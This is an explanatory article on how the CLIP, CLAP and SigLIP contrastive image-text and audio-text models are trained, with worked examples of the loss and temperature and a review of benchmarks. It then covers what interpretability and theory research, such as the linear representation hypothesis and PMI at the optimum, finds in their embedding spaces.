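# CLIP and CLAP: how contrastive image-text and audio-text embedding spaces are built, and what interpretability research finds in them

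## How CLIP and CLAP are built and trained

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI published in 2021. CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining) does the same with sound instead of images. Two groups published models called CLAP in 2022, one at Microsoft and one around LAION, a non-profit organisation that collects open training data. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the list for a picture or recording similar to the list for its caption. A program can then search a photo archive by description, sort recordings into categories that a user types in, or pass the numbers to a larger system that writes captions or generates sound.

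The lists of numbers capture much of what is in the picture or recording, but no single number has an obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside neural networks, have been looking for patterns in these lists that represent "dog", "red" or "siren". Their findings depend a lot on how engineers built and trained the two networks.

### Embeddings and zero-shot classification

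An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the input's embedding. Images, sounds and text are different kinds of input, or modalities. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and CLAP has an audio encoder and a text encoder. Both encoders in a model output vectors of the same length, for instance 512 numbers, so the embeddings of a photo and a sentence are two points in the same 512-dimensional space, called the model's shared space.

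The model divides every embedding by its length, which leaves only its direction. For example, the two-dimensional vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of two such vectors is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is called cosine similarity, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are at right angles.

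To classify a photo of a dog as dog, cat or car, the user turns each label into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder computes an embedding for each sentence. The image encoder computes one for the photo. Suppose the photo's cosine similarities to the three sentences are 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18 (invented numbers). The predicted label is "dog", which has the highest similarity. To get probabilities, the program multiplies the similarities by a fixed factor, here 100, and applies the softmax, which raises *e* to each product and divides by the sum of the results. That gives about 0.993 for dog, 0.007 for cat and 0.0001 for car.

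The same method works for sound. For a recording of an ambulance, the user might write "This is a sound of siren", "This is a sound of rain" and "This is a sound of dog barking". If their similarities to the recording are 0.41, 0.12 and 0.35, the answer is "siren". A softmax is unsuitable if a dog may also be barking as the ambulance passes, because raising one label's probability lowers the others. The program can then accept both labels by putting each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

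This procedure is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on these classes. An ordinary classifier has a fixed output layer with one set of weights for each class, and it learns those weights from labelled examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, that the zero-shot procedure amounts to a linear classifier that uses the sentence embeddings as the weights, so the text encoder generates them from a description of each class.

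### One step of training

CLIP trains on images paired with the text that went with them on the web, and CLAP trains on recordings paired with descriptions. At each step the program draws a batch of *N* pairs and does the following.

1. The image (or audio) encoder computes a vector for each of the *N* inputs, and the text encoder a vector for each of the *N* captions. These first vectors may differ in length. In Microsoft's first CLAP model the audio vector has 2,048 numbers and the text vector 768.
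2. A projection, one for each encoder, maps both kinds of vector to the length of the shared space. In CLIP and in Microsoft's first CLAP the projection is a single learned matrix; in LAION's CLAP it is a small network of two layers.
3. The program scales every embedding to length 1.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which fills an *N*-by-*N* table. The *N* true pairs lie on the diagonal. The other *N*² − *N* cells are mismatches, a photo of a beach next to a caption about a train.
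5. It multiplies the table by a number *s*, the scale, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the true pairs stand out from the mismatches.
6. It adjusts the encoders, the projections and *s* by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image or sound *i* and $t_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_j\cdot t_i}}\right]
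$$

The first fraction is a softmax along a row of the table, and gives the probability of image *i*'s own caption among the *N* captions in the batch. The second is a softmax down a column, and gives the probability of caption *i*'s own image. Averaging the two makes the loss symmetric. Researchers call it a contrastive loss, or InfoNCE, after a 2018 paper that popularised it. Radford and colleagues trace the formula to a 2016 paper on metric learning.

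The loss treats each image and the captions from other pairs in the batch as mismatches, on the assumption that they are unrelated. If two photos of dogs are in the same batch, the loss pushes each away from the other's caption, though both captions may fit both photos. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect".

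Before adopting the contrastive loss, Radford and colleagues trained a network to write an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a benchmark of photos in 1,000 categories) three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing that target with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster. The exact wording of web captions varies too much to be a sensible target, and learning which caption belongs to which image is easier.

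### The temperature

Many papers write the scale *s* as $1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature, so a small temperature means a large scale. The effect of the scale is visible in one row of a three-pair batch where the matching caption has cosine similarity 0.3 with the image and the two mismatched captions have 0.2 each.

| Scale *s* | Scaled similarities | Probability of the match | Loss for this row |
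|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 30, 20, 20 | 0.99991 | 0.00009 |

Guessing uniformly among three captions gives a loss of 1.10. At a scale of 1, the row's loss is only slightly lower. At 10, pulling the match closer can still reduce the loss substantially, while at 100 the loss is almost zero and the row contributes very little to further learning. A larger scale also increases the loss on errors. If the match has a similarity of 0.2 and one of the mismatches has 0.3, the loss is 1.55 at a scale of 10 and 10.0 at a scale of 100.

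Cosine similarities need scaling because they can't exceed 1. CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs. With a scale of *s* = 1, an image with similarity 1 to its own caption and 0 to the 32,767 others would still have a loss of 9.4, against 10.4 for pure guessing. With *s* = 100, a lead of 0.1 over every mismatch brings the loss down to 0.9. A large scale therefore lets the model reach a low loss with small differences in cosine similarity, so it's normal for a true pair in CLIP to have a similarity far below 1.

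Radford and colleagues made the scale a parameter that training adjusts along with the weights. They started it at the equivalent of $\tau$ = 0.07 (a scale of about 14) and capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

### What went into CLIP

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from publicly available web sources. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and article titles from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. They trained eight models from scratch. Five use a ResNet as the image encoder, an older kind of network that slides small filters over the image. The other three use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. The name ViT-L/14 means the large version with patches of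 14 by 14 pixels. The text encoder is also a Transformer, with 63 million parameters in its basic size, and its output at the last position of the sentence represents the whole sentence. The shared space of the Vision Transformer models has 512 or 768 dimensions, depending on the model.

The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Most of the paper's main results come from this model after one more pass through the data at a higher resolution. It labelled 76.2% of ImageNet photos correctly zero-shot, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier attempt of this kind. The original ResNet-50 reached the same accuracy as CLIP after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos.

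Part of the 76.2% accuracy comes from how the labels are worded. The label "crane" alone can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Putting the label into "A photo of a …" added 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. CLIP performed poorly on satellite images, tumour detection, counting objects and German traffic signs.

The paper compares zero-shot classifiers, whose weights come from text, with classifiers fitted on labelled images using the same image embeddings. The fitted classifiers scored 10 to 25 points higher on most of the datasets. This matters for later attempts to interpret the embeddings, because it shows that the image embeddings hold information that can't be retrieved with the text embeddings of the class names.

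### What changes with sound

The audio encoders in the first CLAP models take a spectrogram as input rather than the raw sound wave. A spectrogram is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and each cell gives the energy of one frequency band at one moment. Because it resembles a greyscale image, network designs from image recognition can be reused with few changes. LAION's version turns ten seconds of sound into a grid of 1,024 time steps by 64 frequency bands.

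Audio models need a way to handle recordings of different lengths. Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *CLAP*, the Microsoft paper, cut a random five-second piece out of each recording and padded shorter ones. This is simple, but the piece may not match the caption. If a dog barks only at the end of a 20-second recording, the caption "a dog barks" will sometimes be paired with five seconds of silence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, the paper behind LAION's model, used ten-second inputs. For longer recordings, their encoder takes a compressed version of the whole recording and three ten-second slices from its beginning, middle and end, and merges them in its first layers. Merging helped find long recordings from their descriptions, but its effect on zero-shot classification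 was mixed. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.0% on ESC-50, a set of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes such as sneezing or dog barking, and rose from 73.2% to 75.8% on a set of city sounds.

The larger problem was a lack of data. Elizalde and colleagues had 128,010 audio-text pairs from four captioned collections, about one for every 3,000 image-text pairs that CLIP had. They therefore started from two separately pretrained encoders, the language model BERT and CNN14, a convolutional network trained to recognise sounds on two million clips. They also tested the effect of freezing these encoders. With both frozen, so that training changed little more than the two projection matrices that align them, accuracy on ESC-50 was 55.6%, where guessing gives 2%. Also training the audio encoder raised accuracy to 64.2%, training the text encoder instead raised it to 76.3%, and training both raised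 it to 82.6%.

The 82.6% was above the 81% that the paper gives for human listeners. The model recognised spoken keywords only 10.6% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. The training captions describe events and places, and they rarely mention what anyone is saying.

Wu and colleagues collected 633,526 pairs from eight public websites. They also made captions for AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips that have tags ("siren", "speech") but no sentences. They tried both a template, "The sound of" followed by the tags, and sentences written from the tags by a language model, T5. The T5 sentences did better than the template on most retrieval measures, usually by a point or two. Adding AudioSet brought the training set to 2.5 million clips, and the best zero-shot score on ESC-50 was 91.0%. The group also replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in the generated captions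 to reduce gender bias. As a result, these captions contain nothing from which the model could learn to tell a man's voice from a woman's, which matters to anyone who later searches the embeddings for that distinction.

Microsoft's second CLAP model, described in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang, 2023), was trained on 4.6 million audio-text pairs. Its audio encoder had first been trained on 22 audio tasks, and its text encoder was GPT-2. Accuracy rose to 93.9% on ESC-50, and from 16% to 31.5% on one emotion-recognition set because the training data now included emotional speech. More pairs did not always improve results. A rival model trained on 500,000 pairs scored slightly higher on ESC-50, and Wu and colleagues had already found that adding LAION's data improved retrieval on one caption dataset and worsened it on another.

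| Model | Image or audio encoder | Text encoder | Shared space | Pairs | Early zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | ResNet or Vision Transformer | Transformer | 512 or 768 dimensions (Vision Transformers) | 400 million | 76.2%, ImageNet |
| Microsoft CLAP (2022) | CNN14 | BERT | 1,024 dimensions | 128,010 | 82.6%, ESC-50 |
| LAION-CLAP (2022) | HTSAT, a transformer for sound | RoBERTa | 512 dimensions | 633,526, or 2.5 million with AudioSet | 91.0%, ESC-50 |
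| Microsoft CLAP (2023) | HTSAT after 22 audio tasks | GPT-2 | 1,024 dimensions | 4.6 million | 93.9%, ESC-50 |

Batches were also smaller than CLIP's, with 768 to 4,608 pairs at LAION, depending on the dataset, and 1,536 in Microsoft's 2023 model. The ESC-50 clips come from Freesound, a website where people share recordings, and so does part of the training data of most CLAP models. According to *SonicCaps* (2026), this overlap may inflate the audio models' scores in the ESC-50 column, so its evaluation adds FoleyBench, a set of 5,000 clips from video that none of the compared models had trained on.

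### The sigmoid loss

The softmax in the contrastive loss ties every pair in the batch to every other, because each probability has the whole row or column in its denominator. Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced it with a separate yes-or-no decision for each cell of the table. Their model is SigLIP, and its loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,x_i\cdot t_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}
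$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and *b* is a second learned number, the bias. The bias is there because mismatches vastly outnumber matches. Take a batch of 32,768 pairs at the start of training, with a scale of 10 and all similarities near 0. Without a bias every mismatch costs 0.69, which adds up to some 22,700 for each image, and the first steps of training would go into undoing that. Zhai and colleagues therefore start *b* at −10. Each cell then begins with a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true share of matches in such a batch, and the mismatches cost about 1.5 for each image in total.

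Because the loss for each cell doesn't depend on the other cells, processors can compute the table piece by piece without holding all of it in memory. Four of Google's chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss, but only 2,048 with softmax. In the paper's experiments, the sigmoid loss was clearly better at batch sizes below 16,000 pairs. It performed best at about 32,000, and softmax still didn't overtake it at its own best batch size of 98,000. Zhai and colleagues increased the batch size to a million for a variant with a frozen image encoder, but gained very little.

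For zero-shot classification, people usually still apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains. The bias then has no effect because it adds the same amount to every class's score. Like CLIP, SigLIP has a modality gap, meaning that its image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space.

### Which encoders people use in late 2026

The scores above are out of date, and the SigLIP family has taken over much of the practical use of image-text models. Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, usually contain an image encoder from a CLIP-type model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks such encoders by how well the finished system answers questions about images, charts and documents, and versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, take the first nine places. *No Hard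 Negatives Required* (2026) compares models on finding images from text and text from images, where SigLIP averages 77.1 and OpenAI's CLIP 70.0, both with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) uses the larger SigLIP SO400M/14 as its baseline, with an average zero-shot accuracy of 71.2% over a dozen datasets, several of them designed to be hard.

OpenAI's 2021 CLIP model is still used, partly because an encoder that is better for retrieval is not always better for explanation. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP to explain the decisions of other image classifiers through concepts. SigLIP scores much higher than CLIP on photos of faces (0.633 against 0.409, where higher is better), but CLIP scores slightly higher on everyday scenes (0.331 against 0.318).

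The change is more drastic for audio, because enough data finally became available. In *LAION-Audio-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) collected 1.48 billion audio clips and filtered them down to 365 million with captions, nearly the size of CLIP's original dataset. They used these to train CLAP2, a family of five models, from scratch. They tested the models on MAEB-30, a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, of which 18 involve speech, six music and six other sounds.

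| Model | All 30 tasks | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 35.2 | 26.4 | 68.4 | 28.3 |
| Microsoft CLAP (2023) | 37.3 | 29.2 | 68.0 | 30.9 |
| GLAP | 44.1 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 23.4 |
| CLAP2-L, the largest | 53.6 | 54.6 | 76.2 | 27.9 |

GLAP is the best of the earlier contrastive audio-text models compared. CLAP2 beats it, and also beats systems with several billion parameters by tenths of a point. Most of the gain over the earlier models is in speech, on which they had hardly any training. On the six tasks with other sounds, such as the dogs and sirens CLAP started with, Microsoft's 2023 model is still three points ahead of CLAP2-L.

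The captions have changed too. Two audio language models wrote the captions for 94% of the 500 million clips from which Wijngaard and colleagues took their final set. Generating captions from tags, a stopgap in 2022, has thus become the normal source of text for audio. The new encoders have little chance to learn anything the captioning models fail to detect or name.

Meta took the same approach a year earlier. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one set of encoders for sound, video and text on about 100 million clips with machine-written captions. Instead of a spectrogram, their audio encoder takes the output of another network that compresses the raw wave into 25 vectors a second. Given a description from the AudioCaps dataset, the model ranks the right recording first 45.8% of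 the time, up from 35.4% for the best earlier model. On VGGSound, a dataset of labelled video sound, they report 47.1% against an earlier best of 36.0%. Wu and colleagues had already reported 46.2% in 2022, so the two groups evidently measure it differently, and I would not read much into the one-point difference.

The older CLAP models are still used as a baseline. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that plain zero-shot CLAP scores 82 to 91% on ESC-50, depending on the prompt and model version. It also describes a method that adds 4.6 to 9.2 points on three sound datasets, without labels or further training, by using how the unlabelled test clips group together.

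### The linear representation hypothesis

An embedding has several hundred numbers, and a photo can show any of many thousands of things that people have names for. One number for each thing is therefore out of the question. Most attempts to take the embeddings apart rest on a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to both CLIP and CLAP. An embedding *x*, on this view, is approximately a sum

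$$
x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_p d_p
$$

in which each $d_k$ is a direction in the space that belongs to one concept (a property a person can name), each $z_k$ is the strength of that concept in this input, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The embedding of a photo of a red car might be 0.6 times the "car" direction plus 0.3 times "red" plus 0.2 times "street". If that is right, one can read off a concept by measuring how far the embedding extends along its direction, and change "red" to "blue" by subtracting one vector and adding another.

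The number of directions *p* can be much larger than the number of dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles, and these interfere little with each other as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. The hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions is older than CLIP. *Capsule Lens* (2026) traces it to word embeddings, where the step from "man" to "woman" turned out to be roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

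CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is evidence for the hypothesis, even without examining the model's internals. The zero-shot classifier is linear, with one direction for each class, and it classifies three quarters of ImageNet images correctly. So for many concepts, there is a direction that separates images with the concept from images without it. This is weaker than the hypothesis, because it doesn't show that the whole embedding is a sum of a few such directions, or that the direction of the word "dog" is the one along which photos of dogs differ from other photos.

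Elsewhere the hypothesis has known exceptions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) judges that the evidence supports it in many contexts, but notes that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Whether these circles are real exceptions is disputed. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), such circles appear in a network that only compresses ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, as neighbouring months do. The same study finds other features, whose exact value along a direction carries the meaning, that may not fit the additive picture.

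People mean different things when they say that a model represents concepts linearly. Some mean that each concept has a direction, others that concepts add and scale as vectors do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work has often not treated the hypothesis as falsifiable, and they ask researchers to first specify the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature, and the dataset. "CLIP represents concepts linearly" does not meet that standard. A testable version would be that, in the output embeddings of ViT-L/14, one direction separates photos with a dog from photos without one in a given dataset.

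### Why these models attract interpretability research

The first attraction of these models is that their text embeddings can be used to name directions. Someone who finds a direction in an image-only network has to look at the pictures that activate it and guess a name. In CLIP or CLAP, the direction lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so one can embed a few thousand words and see which lie closest. This works only as well as the text embeddings align with the image or audio embeddings. Sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn a large set of directions from the embeddings) can also find the directions, with text used only to name them.

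The second is practical. Other systems use the embeddings as they are, including their flaws. *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from audio captioning. A captioning program can be trained on text alone by learning to reconstruct sentences from their CLAP text embeddings. After training, the audio encoder replaces the text encoder, and the program captions recordings. The modality gap makes these captions a good deal worse, because the audio embeddings differ from the text embeddings the program was trained on. *COMET* tries to fix this.

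Engineers also use CLAP to guide text-to-sound generation, judge the results, and filter training data for later models. Vyas and colleagues filtered training data this way at scale. Two weak captioning programs each described every clip, a CLAP-type model scored how well each description fitted the sound, and a language model wrote the final caption from the descriptions and scores. For a clip of a steam train, one program described a chugging train with a whistle, which scored 0.50, and the other described somebody using a wrench on a typewriter, which scored −0.08.

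## Why matching images, sounds and captions end up close together

Researchers describe the two encoders of CLIP or CLAP as aligned, and they use the word in two senses. In the weaker sense, matching pairs rank above mismatches. Each photo is more similar to its own caption than to any other caption, and each caption is more similar to its own photo than to any other photo:

$$
x_i\cdot t_i > x_i\cdot t_j \quad\text{and}\quad x_i\cdot t_i > x_j\cdot t_i \qquad\text{for all } j\neq i
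$$

In the stronger sense of "close together", the two embeddings of a pair are identical ($x_i = t_i$), so their cosine similarity is 1. Search and zero-shot classification need only the ranking of similarities. The contrastive loss also depends only on how much higher each true pair scores than the mismatches in its row and column, so adding the same amount to every cell of the similarity table leaves the loss unchanged.

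A small construction shows how far apart the two senses can be. Start with a model in which every photo coincides with its caption. Multiply all the embeddings by √0.5 and give each one an extra coordinate, √0.5 for photos and −√0.5 for captions, which brings every vector back to length 1. A cosine similarity of *c* then becomes 0.5*c* − 0.5. True pairs fall from 1 to 0, so every photo is now at right angles to its own caption, and a mismatch that had 0.96 falls to −0.02. The ranking is the same as before, and if the scale *s* doubles, so is the loss. (Real models do keep their modalities apart, for reasons that come up in the next section.)

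### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the loss into two parts. They studied a single image encoder *f* whose matching pairs are two random crops of the same photo. As the number *M* of mismatches for each pair grows, the loss minus log *M* approaches

$$
-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,a')}\big[f(a)\cdot f(a')\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[e^{f(a)\cdot f(b)/\tau}\big]\Big]
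$$

where *a* and *a′* are a matching pair and *b* is a photo drawn at random. The alignment term, on the left, is lowest when the two members of every pair coincide. The uniformity term, on the right, is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere of length-1 vectors. The gap between the real loss and this limit shrinks like 1/√*M*, so a hundred times more mismatches make it ten times smaller.

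An encoder can achieve perfect alignment or perfect uniformity and still be useless. If it maps every photo to the same point, matching pairs align perfectly, but no photo can be told from another. Scattering crops at random covers the sphere evenly but leaves each crop's position unrelated to what it shows. Wang and Isola tested this by taking an encoder trained at a poor temperature and training it further on separate measures of alignment and uniformity. Its accuracy dropped when they optimised either measure alone and rose when they optimised both. They also trained several hundred encoders with different mixtures of losses, and the best ones scored well on both measures.

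Training on the two measures instead of the contrastive loss gave mixed results. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but fell from 77.5% to 73.8% for sentence encoders tested on film reviews. The split describes the loss correctly in the limit of infinite batch size, but with finite batches, training on the two parts is not equivalent to training on the contrastive loss.

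A similar result holds for two encoders. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that, for a fixed temperature and an unlimited batch size, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when every image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding and both modalities cover the sphere evenly. The proof assumes that the encoders can produce any arrangement of points. If the image and text embeddings lie in two different flat slices of the space, the pairs can't all coincide.

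The same web caption can go with thousands of photos. If every pair had to coincide, the caption "my dog" would need the same embedding as all the photos posted with it, and those photos would need the same embedding as all their other captions, until nearly everything was in one place. Wang and Isola describe a version of this problem for random crops from a finite set of photos, where no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. When the pairing is loose, where the embeddings should go depends on how often each photo and caption occur together.

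### What the similarity measures at the optimum

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, the paper that gave InfoNCE its name, worked out the optimum. Take a caption *b* and a batch of *N* photos. One photo comes from the photos that go with *b*, where photo *a* has probability $p(a\mid b)$. The other *N* − 1 come from the whole collection, where it has probability $p(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that photo $a_i$ is the match is

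$$
\frac{p(a_i\mid b)/p(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(a_j\mid b)/p(a_j)}
$$

The model's own estimate is the softmax down a column of the table, $e^{s\,x_i\cdot t}/\sum_j e^{s\,x_j\cdot t}$. The loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, and the two formulas have the same shape. So $e^{s\,x\cdot t}$ has to be proportional to $p(a\mid b)/p(a)$. Taking the logarithm, and writing the ratio symmetrically, gives

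$$
s\,x_a\cdot t_b=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}+C
$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the photo and the caption. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if captions were assigned at random. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance, and negative if less often. Since the temperature is 1/*s*, at the optimum the similarity divided by the temperature equals the PMI plus a constant, and the number of mismatches *N* − 1 no longer appears.

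The column softmax alone would allow a different constant *C* for each caption, as the proof in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows for a one-directional loss, and the row softmax alone would allow a different *C* for each photo. Because CLIP and CLAP use both, *C* can't depend on the caption or the photo, so it must be the same for every pair.

The same reasoning applies to SigLIP's sigmoid loss. A batch has *N* − 1 mismatches for every match, so the optimal score for an image and a caption, including the bias, is their PMI minus log(*N* − 1). For a batch of 32,768 pairs, this shifts the score by −10.4, which is close to SigLIP's initial bias of −10.

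Because the constant is unknown, a trained CLIP model does not directly give the mutual information between images and text, which is the average PMI over matching pairs. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) makes this point against the widespread use of InfoNCE as an estimator. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log *N* minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, but this bound can never exceed log *N*, which is 10.4 for CLIP's batches, however closely images and captions are related. Wang and Isola cite evidence that training on tighter bounds can produce worse embeddings, which is why they analysed the loss itself.

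Suppose the web contains only two photos, one of a dog and one of a beach, and only two captions, "my dog" and "our holiday". People usually post the dog with "my dog" and the beach with "our holiday", but sometimes they post the dog with "our holiday" because it came along.

| | "my dog" | "our holiday" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | probability 0.4, PMI 0.47 | probability 0.1, PMI −0.92 |
| Beach photo | probability 0.1, PMI −0.92 | probability 0.4, PMI 0.47 |

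Each photo and each caption occurs in half of the posts, so random pairing would give every cell a probability of 0.25. A match has a PMI of log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47, and a mismatch has a PMI of log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. The difference is 1.39, or log 4, because the dog photo appears with "my dog" four times as often as with "our holiday".

At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is lowest when the matching cosine similarity is 1.39 × 0.01 = 0.014 higher than the mismatched one. Similarities of 0.300 and 0.286 meet this condition. So do 1 and 0.986, where each photo coincides with its usual caption and the two photos are less than ten degrees apart. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't determine whether pairs coincide in this example.

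The temperature also limits how strong a relation the model can express. Cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so with a scale of 1 no caption could be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as another, relative to how common each is. With a scale of 100, a difference of 0.07 gives a ratio of about a thousand.

### Too few dimensions

In the toy world, two dimensions are enough for an exact solution. A real collection with a million photos and a million captions has a PMI table of 10¹² cells, which the encoders have to reproduce using 512 numbers for each photo and each caption. The table of dot products is a sum of 512 simple tables, one for each dimension, where each cell is one number for the photo times one number for the caption. Its rank is therefore at most 512. The PMI table generally has a much higher rank, so the encoders can only approximate it.

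Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, worked out what such an approximation keeps in a simplified case. Their encoders are plain matrices, $G_1$ for images and $G_2$ for text, which multiply a list of input features. They also simplify the loss to the average amount by which mismatches score above true pairs, without any softmax, plus a penalty of $(\rho/2)\lVert G_1^{\top}G_2\rVert_F^2$ that stops the matrices from growing without limit. Everything then depends on one table, the centred cross-covariance of the image features $a_i$ and the caption features $b_i$:

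$$
S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)^{\top}
$$

Each cell of *S* measures how much one image feature and one caption feature rise and fall together across the *n* pairs. A singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the table as $S=\sum_j c_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}$, where $u_j$ is a direction among the image features, $v_j$ its partner among the caption features, and $c_j$ the strength of their connection, in descending order. With *r* dimensions in the shared space, the best encoders satisfy

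$$
G_1^{\top}G_2=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}
$$

They keep the *r* strongest connections and drop the rest.

In a hypothetical set of captioned photos, three features vary independently: half the photos show a dog, one in ten shows a beach, and half are grainy. The captions always mention a dog or a beach if there is one, and never the grain. The covariance between "shows a dog" and "mentions a dog" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the beach it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and for the grain it is 0 with every caption feature. A one-dimensional space would store only the dog, and a two-dimensional space would store the dog and the beach. A third dimension would not add the grain, because the grain predicts nothing about the caption. If one photo in a thousand also showed a lighthouse, its covariance with the caption would be about 0.001, so a space with too few dimensions can leave out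 a rare subject even if the captions always mention it.

Nakada and colleagues show that with the real contrastive loss, each step of gradient descent still moves the matrices toward capturing the strongest connections in a cross-covariance table, but the table changes during training. It is the sum of the true pairs minus the mismatches, with weights that depend on the current encoders. A mismatch whose similarity score is close to the match's gets a large weight, and one with a much lower score gets almost none. A lighthouse can therefore have more influence than its frequency alone would give it if it is the only thing that separates a photo from near-identical ones in the batch. Nakada and colleagues derive a similar rule for smooth nonlinear encoders, which are closer to the real networks. These rules describe single steps and do not prove where training ends, so for CLIP itself the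 low-rank account of what gets lost is an informed guess.

Web captions are often wrong, but in this analysis, encoders trained with the simplified loss still recover the main shared features as long as a non-negligible share of the pairs are correctly matched. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same connection to the SVD to build a training method for more than two modalities.

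What an embedding keeps, then, is mainly what the photo or recording predicts about its caption, and the reverse for the caption. The rest is optional, which follows from the PMI formula. Take two photos that go with all captions equally often, for instance the same scene with and without film grain. Their PMI with every caption is the same, so at the optimum

$$
(x_a-x_{a'})\cdot t_b=0\qquad\text{for every caption } b
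$$

If two images have captions that don't distinguish them, their embeddings may be identical or may differ in a direction at right angles to all the caption embeddings. The loss is the same either way. This may partly explain why classifiers fitted on CLIP's image embeddings beat zero-shot ones, since they can use differences between images that a comparison with text embeddings misses. The same would apply to recordings of a man's and a woman's voice whose captions both mention only a "person".

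### Recovering the hidden factors

A photo depends on hidden factors such as the object, its position and the light. If training on pairs could recover these factors, the embeddings would have a meaning independent of the particular model. Statisticians call a hidden factor identifiable if the data determine it, possibly up to a harmless transformation such as a change of units. Without further assumptions, the hidden factors behind a nonlinear process are not identifiable, so every result showing that they can be recovered depends on its assumptions.

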